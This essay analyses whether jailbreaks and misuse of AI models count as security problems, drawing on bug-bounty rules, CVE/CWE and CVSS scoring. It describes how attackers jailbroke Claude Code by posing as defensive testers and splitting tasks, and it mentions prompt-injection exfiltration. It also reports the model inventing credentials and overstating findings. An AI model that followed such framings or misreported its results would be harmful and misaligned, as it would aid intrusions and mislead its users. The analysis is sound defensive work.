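In November 2025, Anthropic reported in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* that a group had used the company's programming tool, Claude Code, against about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic believed the Chinese state sponsored the group, which got into a small number of its targets. The group told the model it was doing defensive tests for a legitimate cybersecurity firm, and split the operation into small tasks that looked harmless on their own.

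Anthropic estimated that the model did 80–90% of the work, with people stepping in at perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign. The model sometimes made up login details or presented public information as a secret discovery, so the attackers had to check its results. Anthropic banned the accounts it identified and notified affected organisations.

The organisations that the group broke into suffered an ordinary violation of confidentiality, which their security staff could describe with existing terms. That harm fits the triad, but it fell on their systems rather than Anthropic's. The group had not taken Claude's weights or read other customers' conversations, so if Anthropic recorded the incident as a privacy violation of Claude, a reader would reasonably but wrongly conclude that Claude had leaked something.

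Anthropic runs Claude on its own computers, so it could detect the campaign, close the accounts and warn the victims, whereas the maker of a compiler cannot normally see what its users compile. This difference weakens the objection that Claude was merely a tool, and that nobody adds a fourth goal to the study of attacks on compilers even though hackers compile malicious programs with them. Anthropic also had safeguards that the group got round, so this case satisfies NIST's 2025 definition as well as the 2024 one.

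Another way to save the triad would be to record which property failed in each attack and who owned the affected asset. The break-ins would then be violations of the confidentiality of other organisations' data, committed with Claude. This is more informative than "misuse", and an incident report could easily include it. But it doesn't cover the Grok case, because the women in the photographs lost dignity and peace of mind, and some may have lost work. These are not properties of any information system.

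### What an owner will pay to protect strangers

The distinction between owner and third-party harm can affect whether a safeguard is worth its cost. Suppose a safeguard costs a model's owner 50,000 and reduces the chance of a serious incident by 0.2. An incident would cost the owner 10,000 in staff time and lost customers, and other people 1,000,000. The 1,000,000 should include only harm that would not have happened without the model, which is hard to measure.

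The safeguard prevents an expected loss of 0.2 × 1,010,000, or 202,000, which is about four times its price. But if the owner bears none of the other people's losses, its own saving is only 0.2 × 10,000, or 2,000. If it has to bear a share s of those losses, through court judgments or settlements, its saving is

0.2 × (10,000 + s × 1,000,000).

| Share of others' losses borne by the owner | Owner's expected saving | Does a 50,000 safeguard pay for itself? |
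|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2,000 | No |
| 5% | 12,000 | No |
| 24% | 50,000 | Exactly |
| 50% | 102,000 | Yes |
| 100% | 202,000 | Yes |

At 5%, an owner that considers only its own costs will not buy the safeguard, although everyone together would be much better off if it did. The share has to exceed 24% before the purchase saves the owner money. In general, the threshold is

s = (price ÷ reduction in probability − owner's own loss) ÷ others' loss.

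A cheaper safeguard lowers the threshold. At a price of 10,000, the threshold would be 4%, so the owner that bears 5% would buy. Anthropic's reduction in the computing cost of its classifiers therefore matters beyond its own budget. Liability is also limited by what a company can pay. If an incident could cost the owner at most 200,000 before it went bankrupt, the safeguard would save it no more than 40,000, and no share of liability would make the purchase worthwhile at the original price.

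The share may depend on whether the owner has a safeguard. Qi and colleagues suggest that an American company with no guardrails could, with caveats, be liable for harm that its model causes. If the company had followed best practice and users bypassed its guardrails, the causal link between the company and the harm might be broken. This rewards companies for installing safeguards, but not necessarily good ones.

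Suppose the chance of an incident is 0.3, and the owner pays 5% of others' losses, or 50,000, if it has no guardrail but nothing if it has one that a court accepts. A token guardrail that costs 5,000 and prevents no incidents would save the owner 0.3 × 50,000, or 15,000, in expected liability. The owner would buy it and still refuse the effective safeguard, which costs 50,000. A court could prevent this by asking how well the guardrail worked, but Qi and colleagues note that the industry has no settled best practice to judge it by.

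American courts are now considering how much of this harm developers should pay for. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Tech Policy Press, 2026), eight state attorneys general sued the company on 14 October 2026. Florida had sued in June, and OpenAI also faced more than a dozen private suits. The states allege that ChatGPT encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has "industry-leading age-specific protections". Victories for the plaintiffs would raise the costs developers expect to bear. But much of the alleged harm fell on ChatGPT's own users, though the allegations about violence come closer to third-party harm.

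A lawsuit over Grok is a clearer example. In January 2026 the writer Ashley St. Clair sued xAI in New York, alleging that Grok had made sexualised images of her without her consent. xAI sued her in return, arguing that X's terms of service required her to bring her claims in Texas. The owner of a service may thus treat an account holder as a customer even when her complaint is about what other people did to her with the service. The former colleague in the earlier example, who has no account with the chatbot company, would at least avoid that argument.

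Congress could also raise the share by statute. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) describes the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft that would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. It was not law in early December 2026, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start. Whether it would cover misuse depends largely on whose intention counts. The group that used Claude to break into other organisations intended the result, but Anthropic did not. If "unintended" means unintended by the developer, the provision could cover misuse. If an action also counts as intended when a user intends it, the provision would cover damage that agents do without a user intending it, but not the misuse that makes up the fourth category.

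### Mail relays and hijacked cameras

Harm to third parties is nothing new in computer security. In the 1990s many mail servers were "open relays", which forwarded messages from anyone to anyone, and spammers used them to send advertisements in bulk. The servers worked as their operators had configured them. The operators paid for some extra traffic, but the recipients bore most of the nuisance. No one had to break in, so an open relay is more like Grok before the January restriction than like a jailbroken chatbot.

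Botnets, networks of hijacked computers, are another precedent. In October 2016, home cameras and other devices infected with a program called Mirai flooded Dyn, a company that helped browsers find websites, with traffic, and many people lost access to services such as Twitter. The cameras' owners may have noticed nothing. In *The Economics of Information Security* (2006), Anderson and Moore had already compared insecure computers to air pollution, because the people who connect them to the internet do not bear the full consequences. The calculation above is an example of their argument.

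The triad fits botnets better than open relays. An infected camera runs a stranger's program, so its integrity has failed even if its owner doesn't care, and Dyn's customers lost availability. With an open relay, there may be no violation on the operator's system until the traffic overwhelms it.

Internet engineers responded to this kind of problem partly with a separate label. *Mailbox Names for Common Services, Roles and Functions* (Crocker, 1997), a technical standard, gave organisations one address, "abuse", for complaints about inappropriate public behaviour and another, "security", for security bulletins and queries. Operators also changed the incentives by compiling lists of open relays and refusing mail from them, so a careless operator's own users could no longer reach many recipients. In the numerical example, if a penalty raised the owner's own loss from 10,000 to 250,000, the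 safeguard would break even with no liability to third parties.

The history therefore shows that language models did not create a new kind of harm. It is weaker evidence against the claim that a separate category is useful, since the people who dealt with spam had also found one useful.

Another objection is that privacy violations can also injure third parties, such as the stranger whose telephone number a model has memorised, so third-party harm cannot distinguish the fourth goal from the other three. Supporters could narrow their definition to third-party harm that doesn't result from a failure of the system's integrity, availability or privacy. But that would define the fourth goal as whatever the triad doesn't cover, which is the same weakness that the broad definition of integrity had.

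### When strangers' losses become the owner's

Defenders of the triad can also argue that harm to third parties becomes harm to the owner through liability and lost reputation. If a jailbreak leads to a lawsuit or a scandal, the owner loses money and customers, which security has always protected. On this view, the former colleague's suffering does not need to be treated as a separate goal, because the company will soon be harmed too.

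The conversion can be very incomplete. In the calculation, an owner that bears 5% of the others' losses records a cost of 60,000 from an incident that costs 1,010,000 in total. The classification would also depend on the law, because the same jailbreak would count as an attack on the owner only in a country that made developers pay.

Reputation is an even less reliable measure, because it depends on publicity. DPD switched off its chatbot at once over a rude poem that hurt nobody outside the company. A scammer who sends a chatbot-written letter to ten thousand bank customers may cause far greater losses, but the victims will probably never learn of the chatbot's role, so its owner's reputation won't suffer.

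## The dispute over calling content misuse AI safety or AI security

If misuse is distinct because it harms outsiders, it may not belong in a taxonomy of security goals. Some researchers call it a matter of AI safety and others a matter of AI security, and both words have several meanings. Much of the disagreement disappears once people define their terms, but the choice of label has affected what funders pay for, which teams governments set up and what companies must do.

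### Dividing the fields by intent

*AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) distinguishes the two fields by whether harm is intended. It defines AI safety as a system's ability to avoid "unintended harmful outcomes" for people, environments or institutions. It defines AI security as a system's ability to withstand intentional attacks on its data, algorithms or operations, and so preserve its confidentiality, integrity and availability.

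They illustrate the difference with a message that Alice sends to Bob over a noisy line. Alice attaches a checksum, a short number calculated from the message. Bob repeats the calculation on what he receives, and if the numbers differ, he knows that noise has changed something. The checksum doesn't protect against an enemy, Eve, who can alter the message and attach a new checksum to match. To detect Eve's changes, Alice calculates the number from the message and a secret key shared only with Bob. The message may be equally garbled in both cases, but defending against a deliberate attacker requires a different tool.

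The illustration fits a jailbreak poorly because a jailbreaker is one of the two parties to the conversation, as if Bob were the attacker, rather than an outsider like Eve. A secret key won't help, because the model receives exactly what the user wrote.

Lin and colleagues nevertheless treat deliberate jailbreaks as a security matter. Their main example of misuse in a security context is an attacker who gets past a model's safety filters to produce malicious code or disinformation. But their definition of security also refers to the confidentiality, integrity and availability of the system's own assets, and jailbreaks fit that triad badly. Lin and colleagues avoid the problem by counting the model's behaviour and functions as assets, much as Zhou and colleagues do. Their boundary between safety and security therefore relies on the broad definition of integrity. If that definition is rejected,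 a jailbreak is intentional but attacks nothing that security protects.

Misuse without a jailbreak is even harder to classify. A swindler who asks for a polite letter from a bank intends harm, so the harm isn't accidental, but the request doesn't attack the model's data, algorithms or operations. Neither definition clearly covers this case, although Lin and colleagues list preventing "intentional misuse" of chatbots under security. "Unintended" could mean unintended by the developer, which would make the letter a safety matter. But that reading would also make the harm from most jailbreaks a safety matter, and intent would no longer separate the two fields.

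Intent is also difficult to observe. Mindgard's apparently innocent prompt is a security matter only if the user wanted violent images, but the model receives the same words from someone who typed it by chance. Qi and colleagues acknowledge a grey area, since many people try to provoke a chatbot out of curiosity or for fun.

### Harmful content as safety, stolen data as security

Another common usage ignores intent and classifies measures by what they protect. Measures against harmful content count as safety, and measures against theft or tampering count as security. Ghosh, Simkin and colleagues (2025), of the chipmaker NVIDIA and the security company Lakera, lean this way in *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems*, which covers AI agents that businesses use. They put harmful content, bias and invented facts under safety, and data theft, poisoned data, denial of service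 and impersonation under security. They also add authenticity and non-repudiation (keeping records good enough that nobody can deny an action) to the triad, but no goal like NIST's misuse enablement.

They soon depart from this division. They list "adversarial threats and misuse" first under security, a category that would include a deliberate request for harmful content. On the same page they call safety "the umbrella system property", covering harm "whether accidental or adversarial". Later they say they will use the two terms interchangeably because both kinds of failure can hurt users.

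Their experiments do keep the labels apart. They released records of 10,796 runs of a research assistant, 5,796 on security and 5,000 on content safety. Deliberately trying to get harmful content out of the assistant counts as a test of safety here, whereas Lin and colleagues would call it security. The disagreement made little difference to the design of the experiment, since both parts consist mostly of attacks, which the researchers ran with and without defences.

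### Safety as the whole field

The *International AI Safety Report* of January 2025, a scientific review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, uses safety as the umbrella term throughout. As Lin and colleagues quote it, safety includes preventing AI from "being used for nefarious purposes", while security means only resilience to "technical interference", such as cyberattacks or leaks of a model's source code. Stamos's slides for a Stanford course, *AI Safety Part I*, similarly list misuse as one of four kinds of AI safety problem, alongside loss of control, accidents and effects on society such as mass unemployment.

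This usage easily covers the swindler's letter, because the harm counts whether or not anyone broke through a safeguard. But readers can no longer tell from the word "safety" whether to expect an accident or an attacker. Qi and colleagues worry that when academics call for "AI safety" rules, they mean to include security, but the policymakers who write the rules will use the narrower meaning and leave attackers out.

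Qi and colleagues don't want one field to absorb the other. They argue for managing both together, and their best reason is mathematical. Let L(θ, x) be the harm that a model θ does in response to a request x. Work on accidents usually tries to find the model with the lowest average harm over a fixed collection of requests:

minimise over θ: average over x of L(θ, x).

Work on attacks assumes that someone will look for the worst request:

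minimise over θ: maximum over x of L(θ, x).

Suppose one ordinary request in a million triggers a dangerous reply. In ten million requests, a developer should expect about ten such replies, which may be tolerable. But an attacker who learns what triggers the reply can get it every time, so a low average rate is little evidence that a model resists jailbreaks. Refusal training that jailbreakers can defeat may still prevent a great deal of accidental harm, so it is a mistake to dismiss it for that reason.

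This gives readers two questions to ask about any safeguard, which is more useful than deciding whether the safeguard belongs to AI safety or AI security. However, it doesn't settle who should deal with the swindler's letter, because the swindler is malicious but the request is ordinary.

### Willison on what the attacker is attacking

Willison wants to distinguish jailbreaking from prompt injection partly because jailbreaking targets the model, while prompt injection targets an application built on it. In the March 2024 essay that set out the distinction, Willison called prompt injection a security issue and described the argument over model "censorship" as a distraction from it. People who dislike safety filters tend to dismiss prompt injection as part of the same issue, although they too would object if a stranger's email made their assistant forward their password resets.

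Willison also warned buyers that a product trained to detect jailbreaks might block a request for a napalm recipe but miss an email with instructions for the assistant to send out sales figures. This is a good practical reason to keep the terms separate.

According to Pillar Security's *The terminology problem causing security teams real risks*, MITRE ATLAS and the 2025 list of risks from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, class jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection because both manipulate a model through crafted input. Pillar Security, which sells protection for AI systems, accepts this logic but thinks it can hide differences that matter to buyers. Schulhoff also considered jailbreaking a kind of prompt injection until a conversation on X changed his mind, as he explains in *Prompt Injection VS Jailbreaking* (2024).

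Willison concedes that the targets of prompt injection and jailbreaking overlap. Many chat products put some of their restrictions in a system prompt, as ChatGPT did with its image-generation rules, so a user can sometimes jailbreak the product by prompt injection. Jailbreaking techniques can also defeat filters meant to catch injected instructions.

The essay's other argument, about stakes, has held up less well. Willison thought the most common risk from a jailbreak was an embarrassing screenshot, and he had not heard of a real crime that required a jailbroken model's help. The break-ins that Anthropic reported in November 2025 show that serious attackers do bypass safeguards, but they don't show that the attackers would have failed without Claude. Even if the stakes are low, that doesn't exclude jailbreaks from security, because Willison treats prompt injection as a security problem and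 his own examples of it include making a translation app talk like a pirate.

### Narayanan and Kapoor on the harmless email

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the assumption, shared by many people on both sides, that a model can be safe or unsafe in itself. They argue in *AI safety is not a model property* (AI Snake Oil newsletter, March 2024) that misuse depends mostly on circumstances the model has no access to.

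Their main example is phishing, in which an email lures someone to a malicious web page or attachment. The email may only mention an urgent deadline and ask the recipient to open a file. The malicious content is in the file, which the attacker never shows to the model. A model would have to refuse to write any emails in order to refuse every phishing email. Disinformation works similarly, because an attacker can ask for an accurate summary of a news story and add the misleading context afterwards.

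They conclude that defences against misuse should mainly sit outside the model, where attackers use its output. For phishing, these are email scanners and website blocklists. They also favour monitoring accounts, since an analyst who looks back over hundreds of requests has much more information than a model judging one request at a time. They allow a few exceptions, such as sexual images of children, which are harmful whatever anyone does with them.

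They first listed intimate images made without consent as another exception, but withdrew it when a reader objected that a model cannot determine whether the person pictured had consented. They still thought that refusing all nudes could be an acceptable tradeoff, unlike refusing all emails. By that reasoning, Grok could not have determined which women on X had consented, but xAI could have decided that editing strangers' photographs into bikini pictures was not worth offering.

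Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replied that it sometimes makes sense to intervene in the model and sometimes in the system around it, and that blanket statements against either don't help. A reader commenting on AI as Normal Technology, the newsletter's later name, accused the essay of confusing the claim that a model's properties are not enough to ensure safety with the claim that they cannot cause a safety problem. The first claim is much easier to defend, and Narayanan and Kapoor come close to it when they write that red teaming (testing by simulated attack) and training models to refuse are not useless. *A Conceptual Model to Guide AI Risk Governance Strategies*, an essay from Columbia University's Knight Institute, calls many of their criticisms compelling but doesn't try to settle the debate.

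Their argument is also less about jailbreaks than its title suggests. They call jailbreaks "potentially fixable" and say they are discussing something more fundamental, misuse that doesn't breach a model's safeguards at all. Their argument therefore applies to the swindler's letter. If they are right, NIST's 2025 definition of misuse enablement, which requires a circumvention, leaves out the misuse that developers are least able to prevent by improving their models. Retrieving a forbidden recipe through a jailbreak is a different case, because the developer has already decided that the model should refuse, whatever the circumstances.

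### New names for two institutes

In February 2025, the UK renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government explained in a press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, that the new name reflected a focus on serious risks "with security implications", such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said that its work "won't change".

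In a letter to the chair of a parliamentary committee, Kyle (2025) added that the change matched what the public expected of such a body and that other parts of his department were dealing with bias. He also wanted the institute to consider risks that models pose without a malicious user, so he wasn't dividing the fields by intent. eWeek contrasted the new focus with the institute's original aim in 2023 of exploring all the risks, including bias and misinformation. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* criticised the change as part of a turn towards military and national security uses of AI.

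Kyle used "security" to mean the security of the country and its citizens, while Lin and colleagues use it to mean the security of the AI system. Someone who uses a model to plan a chemical attack threatens national security even if the model's confidentiality, integrity and availability are intact. The UK institute's new name therefore doesn't support the view that misuse belongs in the triad. The institute still mostly studies harm that systems do to the world, which the engineers would call safety.

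Four months later, the US government dropped "safety" from its AI institute's name without adopting "security". The US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. CIO Dive reported Lutnick's complaint that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". But he also wanted the centre to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025). Carvao (2025) found Lutnick's language somewhat contradictory because the centre was to uphold national security standards without limiting innovators by them. MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*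 quoted a reaction that welcomed the continuation of the institute's "core mission under a new name".

PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026) reported that by November 2026 the centre had another name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. In 2025, weapons and cyberattacks had stayed on both governments' agendas under three different institute names. NIST's taxonomy is a small example of how little the names meant to the people doing the work. Its March 2025 edition came out after the British name change but before the American one, so one of its two new authors belonged to a Security Institute and the other to a Safety Institute.

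AI developers have made a more useful division, between safeguards against misuse and security controls. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied a deployment standard to stop people from using the model for weapons and a security standard to make its weights harder to steal, both under the heading "AI Safety Level 3". OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 also listed safeguards against malicious users separately from security controls. The two kinds of protection need different specialists, but the safeguards depend on security because a thief who has the weights can train the model not to refuse.

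### What the label changes

The usages agree more often than their definitions suggest. The table applies them to five cases, using the simple form of the division by protection.

| Case | Divided by intent | Divided by what a measure protects | Safety as umbrella | UK institute's stated focus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak for weapons instructions | Security | Safety | Safety | Security |
| Jailbreak for insults about a former colleague | Security | Safety | Safety | Probably outside |
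| Fraudulent letter, no safeguard bypassed | Unclear | Safety | Safety | Security |
| Hiring tool that rejects a minority, no attacker | Safety | Safety | Safety | Outside |
| Theft of a model's weights | Security | Security | Both | Not mentioned |

For weapons instructions, the dispute is almost entirely about wording. Both sides want the model to refuse, and a developer would test it against determined attackers under either label. Lin and colleagues and Qi and colleagues both describe the event as a security failure that may lead to a safety failure. The dispute over the hiring tool is a substantive one about scope, because an institute that doesn't focus on bias will presumably spend little on studying it.

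Funders have sometimes separated safety research from security research. Qi and colleagues point to a US National Science Foundation programme on the safety of systems that learn, which excluded research on securing them "against adversaries". DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran a separate programme on defending AI against attack. A researcher with a new defence against jailbreaks would have had good reason to call it safety in some grant applications and security in others, but the foundation's programme would probably have excluded it under either name.

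Qi and colleagues also suggest that the label affects what developers write about. They searched the report on one of Meta's Llama models and found "safety" 299 times and "security" five times, none of them in a discussion of AI security. These counts are weak evidence that security was neglected, because a company that uses "safety" as the umbrella term would describe its tests against attackers under that heading.

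The British institute gained a criminal misuse team along with its new name, despite Kyle's statement about the work staying the same. The team was to work with the Home Office on subjects such as AI-generated images of child abuse. The government could have created it without renaming the institute, so the new name is better seen as a sign of the government's priorities than as their cause. In the US, the centre was still a "tiny" division without a permanent leader in November 2026, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

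Calling something a security matter can also justify secrecy. Qi and colleagues recall that the US often found it easier to share nuclear safety techniques with other countries than nuclear security techniques, because sharing security techniques could expose weaknesses in its own defences. Treating jailbreaks the same way would make it harder for developers to learn from one another's failures, though publishing a working jailbreak has obvious drawbacks. The label may also affect whether a company's bug bounty pays for a report. But the American centre's recent silence has no clear connection with terminology, and its current name contains neither "safety" nor "security". ABC News reports that the centre has stopped publishing its research, and CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September 2026 that the government had not released the voluntary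 testing framework it completed in August.

Medical devices are the clearest case of a label affecting a legal duty. American manufacturers already had to manage safety risks, but the Food and Drug Administration issued guidance in 2014 to make sure they also considered cybersecurity, and Congress made this a requirement in 2022. Qi and colleagues infer that a general duty of safety had not been enough. A law requiring AI developers to make models "safe" could likewise fall short if a court took this to mean safe in ordinary use.

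The June 2026 order against Claude Fable 5 shows how much a government can do by invoking "security". The directive cited national security authorities and also covered a related model, Mythos 5. According to the company's statement, quoted by Willison, the letter gave no specific details of the concern. Anthropic received it at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, and Willison lost access to Fable 5 just before ten that evening. The company maintained that the reported jailbreak was narrow and had revealed only minor, previously known flaws, which other public models could find without a jailbreak. The government relied on export controls and its national security claim, so it didn't need to show that anyone had violated the model's integrity.

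## Whether jailbreaks are reported and scored as security vulnerabilities

AI service operators have to decide what to do with a reported jailbreak, even if nobody has settled how to classify it. Large developers run bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reports of security flaws, and publish rules on which flaws qualify. These rules are indirect evidence of whether companies regard jailbreaks as vulnerabilities, because a company may refuse to pay for a flaw it takes seriously if the reports would be too numerous or too hard to check.

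### What the bounty programmes pay for

Four large developers exclude ordinary jailbreaks from their rewards, but two of them pay well for a rare and dangerous kind.

| Company | Ordinary jailbreaks | Universal jailbreaks on biological threats | Reason or test given |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Excluded, with case-by-case exceptions | Up to $50,000 | No demonstrable safety or abuse impact |
| Anthropic | Excluded | Up to $35,000 | Must work across many questions and reveal detailed harmful information |
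| Google | Excluded | None listed | A reward programme is the wrong format |
| Microsoft | Excluded | None listed | No security impact on other users |

In March 2026, OpenAI added a safety bounty to its existing security bounty. OpenAI (2026) said the new programme would take reports of serious misuse and safety problems that do not count as security vulnerabilities. The programme excludes jailbreaks, which is surprising given that purpose. It does cover hidden text that hijacks another person's AI agent, provided the attack works at least half the time. OpenAI's examples of worthless reports are jailbreaks that produce rude language or information that is easy to find with a search engine, so the page of insults about a former colleague would probably earn nothing.

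OpenAI handles the most dangerous jailbreaks privately. Its *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 for the first prompt that got the model to answer all five biological safety questions from a clean chat without triggering moderation. OpenAI later made the programme ongoing, extended it to GPT-5.6 and doubled the reward.

Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* also focuses on universal jailbreaks. It pays for new ones that defeat the company's Constitutional Classifiers and extract answers to a set of harmful biological questions. The payment depends on how detailed and accurate the answers are, and the maximum has risen from $15,000 in an early round to $25,000 and then $35,000. The program does not cover ordinary software flaws, which Anthropic (2026) has directed to a separate bounty since May 2026.

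Google started a dedicated AI reward programme in October 2025. According to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*, it excludes jailbreaks, prompt injections and "alignment issues", though Google encourages people to report them through its products. The programme pays up to $20,000 for attacks that change a victim's account or data, which prompt injection can do. TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties* puts the maximum at $30,000.

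Microsoft's rules make the clearest distinction between reports of security flaws and reports of harmful content. It gives security flaws in AI systems a severity rating. A prompt injection that steals another user's data is "critical" if the victim doesn't have to do anything, and "important" if the victim must click on something. Harmful content, such as hate speech or weapons information that is hard to find publicly, gets no severity rating and is classed only as in or out of scope for investigation. Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program* pays between $250 and $30,000, but only for flaws rated moderate or higher, so reports of harmful content cannot qualify. Researchers can still submit them under the heading "AI derived harm".

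The Copilot programme also normally pays nothing for prompt injections without a security impact on "users other than the attacker". This wording covers another customer whose mail is exposed by an attack, but not the former colleague who receives a page of insults, because the colleague may never have used Copilot.

When companies do decide which harmful content matters, they tend to consider uplift, which is how much the model adds to what a person could do without it. OpenAI dismisses information that is easy to find with a search engine, and Microsoft considers whether information is already available. An earlier version of Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* excluded harmful uses of AI that were already possible with other tools. Uplift is not part of the triad or of NIST's 2025 definition of misuse enablement, which depends only on whether a user got round a restriction.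 It is closer to the 2024 definition, whose examples were harms.

This modestly supports the view that misuse is a separate goal. The exclusions themselves don't favor any view. If jailbreaks are not security problems, we would expect companies to exclude them. If jailbreaks mainly harm people outside the company, the company bears little of the loss and has little reason to pay for reports. And someone who counts jailbreaks as integrity violations could say that most are too minor to reward.

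### The CERT note, CVE and CWE

The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University has treated jailbreaks as vulnerabilities. It helps researchers and software makers deal with flaws that affect several companies, and it publishes numbered notes about them. In April 2025 it issued VU#667211, *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks*. Two people had each reported a method that worked on several chatbots, and CERT/CC warned that an attacker could use the methods to obtain illicit or dangerous content.

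In the note, CERT/CC described the consequences almost entirely in terms of what an attacker could make, including phishing emails and malware. It did not need to show that a chatbot had lost data or stopped working. It added that the "systemic nature" of the jailbreaks increased the risk, and that an attacker could use a legitimate chatbot as a proxy to hide malicious activity.

A CERT/CC note is separate from a CVE identifier, which labels an individual flaw in the public catalogue that security teams consult. CVE's rules first define a vulnerability as a weakness that someone can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability. The definition then adds conditions that allow someone to violate "an explicit or implicit security policy". A jailbreak fits the second part better than the first, if a provider's content rules count as a security policy.

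Attacks on language models have received CVE identifiers when they cause a familiar kind of damage, such as a data leak. CVE-2025-32711, known as EchoLeak, covers a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an outsider extract a user's data by sending an email. Prompt injection can therefore receive a CVE identifier, but an ordinary jailbreak does not expose another user's data.

A shortage of CVE identifiers for jailbreaks would also be weak evidence about whether they count as vulnerabilities. The CVE catalogue developed around software that customers install and update themselves. When a company changes a chatbot on its own servers, customers usually have nothing to install, so they have less need for an identifier. CVE now allows identifiers for hosted services, as EchoLeak shows, but the earlier focus on installed software may still affect what gets one.

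CWE, a companion catalogue, lists general types of weakness rather than individual flaws. CWE-1427 covers products that build prompts in a way that prevents a model from distinguishing a developer's instructions from a user's input. This describes prompt injection and also covers jailbreaks that override a system prompt. CWE-1426 covers products that fail to check a model's output against the intended security, content or privacy policy. It is the better match for extracting abusive text from a chatbot because it includes content policy, but it describes the failed safeguard rather than the harm that follows. CWE-1426 is closer to NIST's 2025 definition than to the 2024 one.

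### Whether a jailbreak can be patched

The usual argument against treating jailbreaks like other vulnerabilities is that nobody can patch them. OpenAI made this argument when it launched its first bug bounty in 2023, writing that model safety issues "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed" (quoted in thevergetoday.pages.dev's *Openai bug bounty chatgpt no jailbreak*).

If a website accepts a forged password token, a programmer can correct the faulty check and repeat the attack to confirm that it fails. Jailbreaks are harder to fix because an attacker may reword a prompt that the developer has blocked. Training the model to refuse more broadly may stop the reworded version too, but it may also make the model refuse harmless requests. Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* adds that there may be infinitely many jailbreaks and that it is hard to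 tell whether two reports describe the same one.

Duplicates are a serious problem for a programme that pays per report. Suppose a company offers $500 for each new jailbreak, and a researcher rewords one successful prompt in a hundred ways. If the company accepts them all as new, it owes $50,000, as much as OpenAI offers for a universal jailbreak on biology, but has learned little more than it did from the first report.

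A recent complaint shows how hard it is to confirm a repair. CERT/CC recorded in 2025 that various vendors had altered their services to prevent the jailbreaks described in its note. In December 2026, iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026), a Greek news report, described a researcher's claim that one of these jailbreaks, Inception, still worked on Claude with exactly the same prompts after Anthropic had marked it "resolved". The researcher also said that Anthropic had not answered his reports. This is one person's account, and even if accurate, it doesn't show whether the repair failed or a later model brought the weakness back.

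Like jailbreaks, prompt injection is hard to patch, but companies already treat it as a security problem. Willison quotes researchers who expect that defending against injection will remain "a perpetual whack-a-mole game" unless models learn to recognise who is speaking. OpenAI still pays for reports of injections that hijack a victim's agent, and by requiring them to work half the time, it accepts that they won't always succeed. Security teams also deal with phishing and weak passwords, which no single patch will remove.

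A company can make jailbreaks discrete enough to reward, as the biology programmes do, by fixing the questions in advance, requiring a single method to get answers to all of them, and paying for each method only once. The objection is therefore a good reason to design a different bounty for jailbreaks, but not to deny that they are security vulnerabilities.

### Scoring a jailbreak with CVSS

Many security teams decide which flaws to deal with first using the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which gives each flaw a base score from 0 to 10. Version 4.0 appeared in 2023, but version 3.1 remains in wide use and has simpler arithmetic.

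A scorer first rates the loss of confidentiality (C), integrity (I) and availability (A) as none, low or high, which the system converts to 0, 0.22 or 0.56. If the damage stays within the vulnerable system, the impact is

Impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − C) × (1 − I) × (1 − A)].

The three losses enter the formula in exactly the same way, so a high loss of confidentiality counts as much as a high loss of integrity. The scorer then rates how easy the attack is:

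Exploitability = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI.

AV is where the attack can come from, AC is how complex it is, PR is what privileges the attacker needs, and UI is whether another person has to do something. For example, a simple jailbreak might get a chatbot that is open to anyone on the internet to write a page of insults. The attacker works remotely (AV = 0.85), the attack is easy (AC = 0.77), it needs no special privileges (PR = 0.85), and no other user has to act (UI = 0.85). Exploitability is 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85, or 3.89.

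The base score is the sum of impact and exploitability, capped at 10 and rounded up to one decimal place. If the impact is zero, the score is zero, however easy the attack is. The score for this jailbreak therefore depends on what impact, if any, the scorer thinks a jailbreak has.

| How the scorer understands the jailbreak | C | I | A | Impact | Base score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The system loses nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.0 |
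| Minor loss of integrity | 0 | 0.22 | 0 | 1.41 | 5.3 |
| Serious loss of integrity | 0 | 0.56 | 0 | 3.60 | 7.5 |
| Serious loss of confidentiality | 0.56 | 0 | 0 | 3.60 | 7.5 |

If one user deletes the insults and another sends them to everyone at the former colleague's workplace, the two cases have the same score within each row. The formula has no variable for what happened to the colleague, who is neither the chatbot nor one of its users. Replacing the insults with instructions for making a poison would not change the score either, unless the scorer changed one of the three ratings.

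A scorer worried about the poison might rate the integrity loss as high. This would raise the score, but it would record danger to other people as damage to the chatbot. The scoring system has a separate "scope" setting for damage that spreads beyond the vulnerable component, but it was meant for other computing resources, such as a server that runs the vulnerable program. The setting only changes how the same three losses are weighted, so a jailbreak that causes none of them still scores zero.

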